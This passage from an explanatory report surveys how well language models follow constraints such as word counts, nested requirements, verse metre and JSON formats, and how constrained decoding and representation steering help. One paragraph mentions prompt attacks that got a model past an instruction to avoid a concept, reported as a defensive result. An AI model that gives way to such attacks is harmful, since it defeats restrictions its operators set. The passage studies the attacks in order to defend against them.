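| Model | Exact number of words | Exact number of characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Four open-weight models | 37.0–48.6% | 24.1–32.3% |

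The best model follows word-count instructions almost perfectly, at least for the texts in this test. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models generally met length requirements for short texts but struggled with long ones.

Requirements nested inside other requirements were harder to meet. A request might ask for a report with three sections, two subsections in the first, and a certain word in one of those subsections. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 86.7% of prompts without nesting, but in 35.3% of those with three levels. A response fails if it misses a single requirement, so even a fairly reliable model can score low on a long list.

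Goldstein and colleagues found a different weakness, in meeting requirements that apply to a whole document. Leading models did very well when each requirement applied to one section, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.96 out of 1. When requirements applied to the whole text, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.71, and none of the 17 models scored above 0.85 on any set of these tasks. Some of these failures may be errors by the judge, a language model whose F1 score against human judgements was only 0.73. Models newer than those in these two tests are already available and may do better.

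Poetic form depends on sound, but a model's tokens encode spelling, which shows sound only indirectly. *Chandomitra* (2025) asked models for Sanskrit verse in a metre with 32 syllables. Of the outputs analysed from large commercial models, 21.6% had the right number of syllables, but even these consistently broke the pattern of light and heavy syllables. With constrained decoding, a base model produced correctly formed verse 92.61% of the time, with a slight loss of meaning. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested rhyme in modern Greek poems. Fewer than 4% of the poems were valid at first, but adding a rule-based sound checker and letting the model try again raised this to 73.1%.

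Prompting alone doesn't reliably make a model follow a strict data format. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine models for JSON that met detailed rules about names, lengths and allowed values. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in formatting marks that the program didn't accept. Removing the marks fixed only 48% of these outputs, because the rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit.

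Retrying helped a great deal. When the program returned the error message and allowed up to three more attempts at each step, 948 of 973 runs finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 failures. In all 24, the first error message missed a length violation because of the formatting marks, so the model received that feedback late. Verma suggests removing the marks before checking the rules, but did not test whether this reduces the failures.

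### Where plug-in steering is still in use

Constrained decoding is the form of steering that most users meet, usually without knowing it. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use it in their structured-output modes, where the user supplies a description of the required JSON. It also takes little compute, because a program can work out the allowed tokens for each state of the rule in advance, leaving only a quick lookup at each step (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

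These modes support only part of the JSON description language, and they can fail on large tasks. *ExtractBench* asked models to fill in 369 fields from company reports, and none produced a valid result with either a prompt or a structured-output mode. On simpler documents, the structured mode sometimes made the extracted information less accurate. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that small models make errors of meaning even when their output is perfectly formatted. A program that uses the output therefore still has to check its content.

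Steering by attribute has a narrower role. It suits small models that run on a user's own device, such as the chatbot for grammar practice, and properties that a program can measure more easily than a person can describe, such as reading time. It can also make a restriction harder to evade. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions to keep a concept out of a model's answers. The interventions withstood prompt attacks that defeated an instruction to avoid the concept, probably because a user cannot simply tell the model to ignore a change to its activations.

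*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses a gradient method to steer text towards six levels of thinking that teachers use to plan lessons, from remembering facts to creating something new. Under AxBench's scoring, the method did better than the other steering methods tested on five of the six levels. All of the methods did badly on remembering, because the models kept elaborating when the task called for a plain fact.
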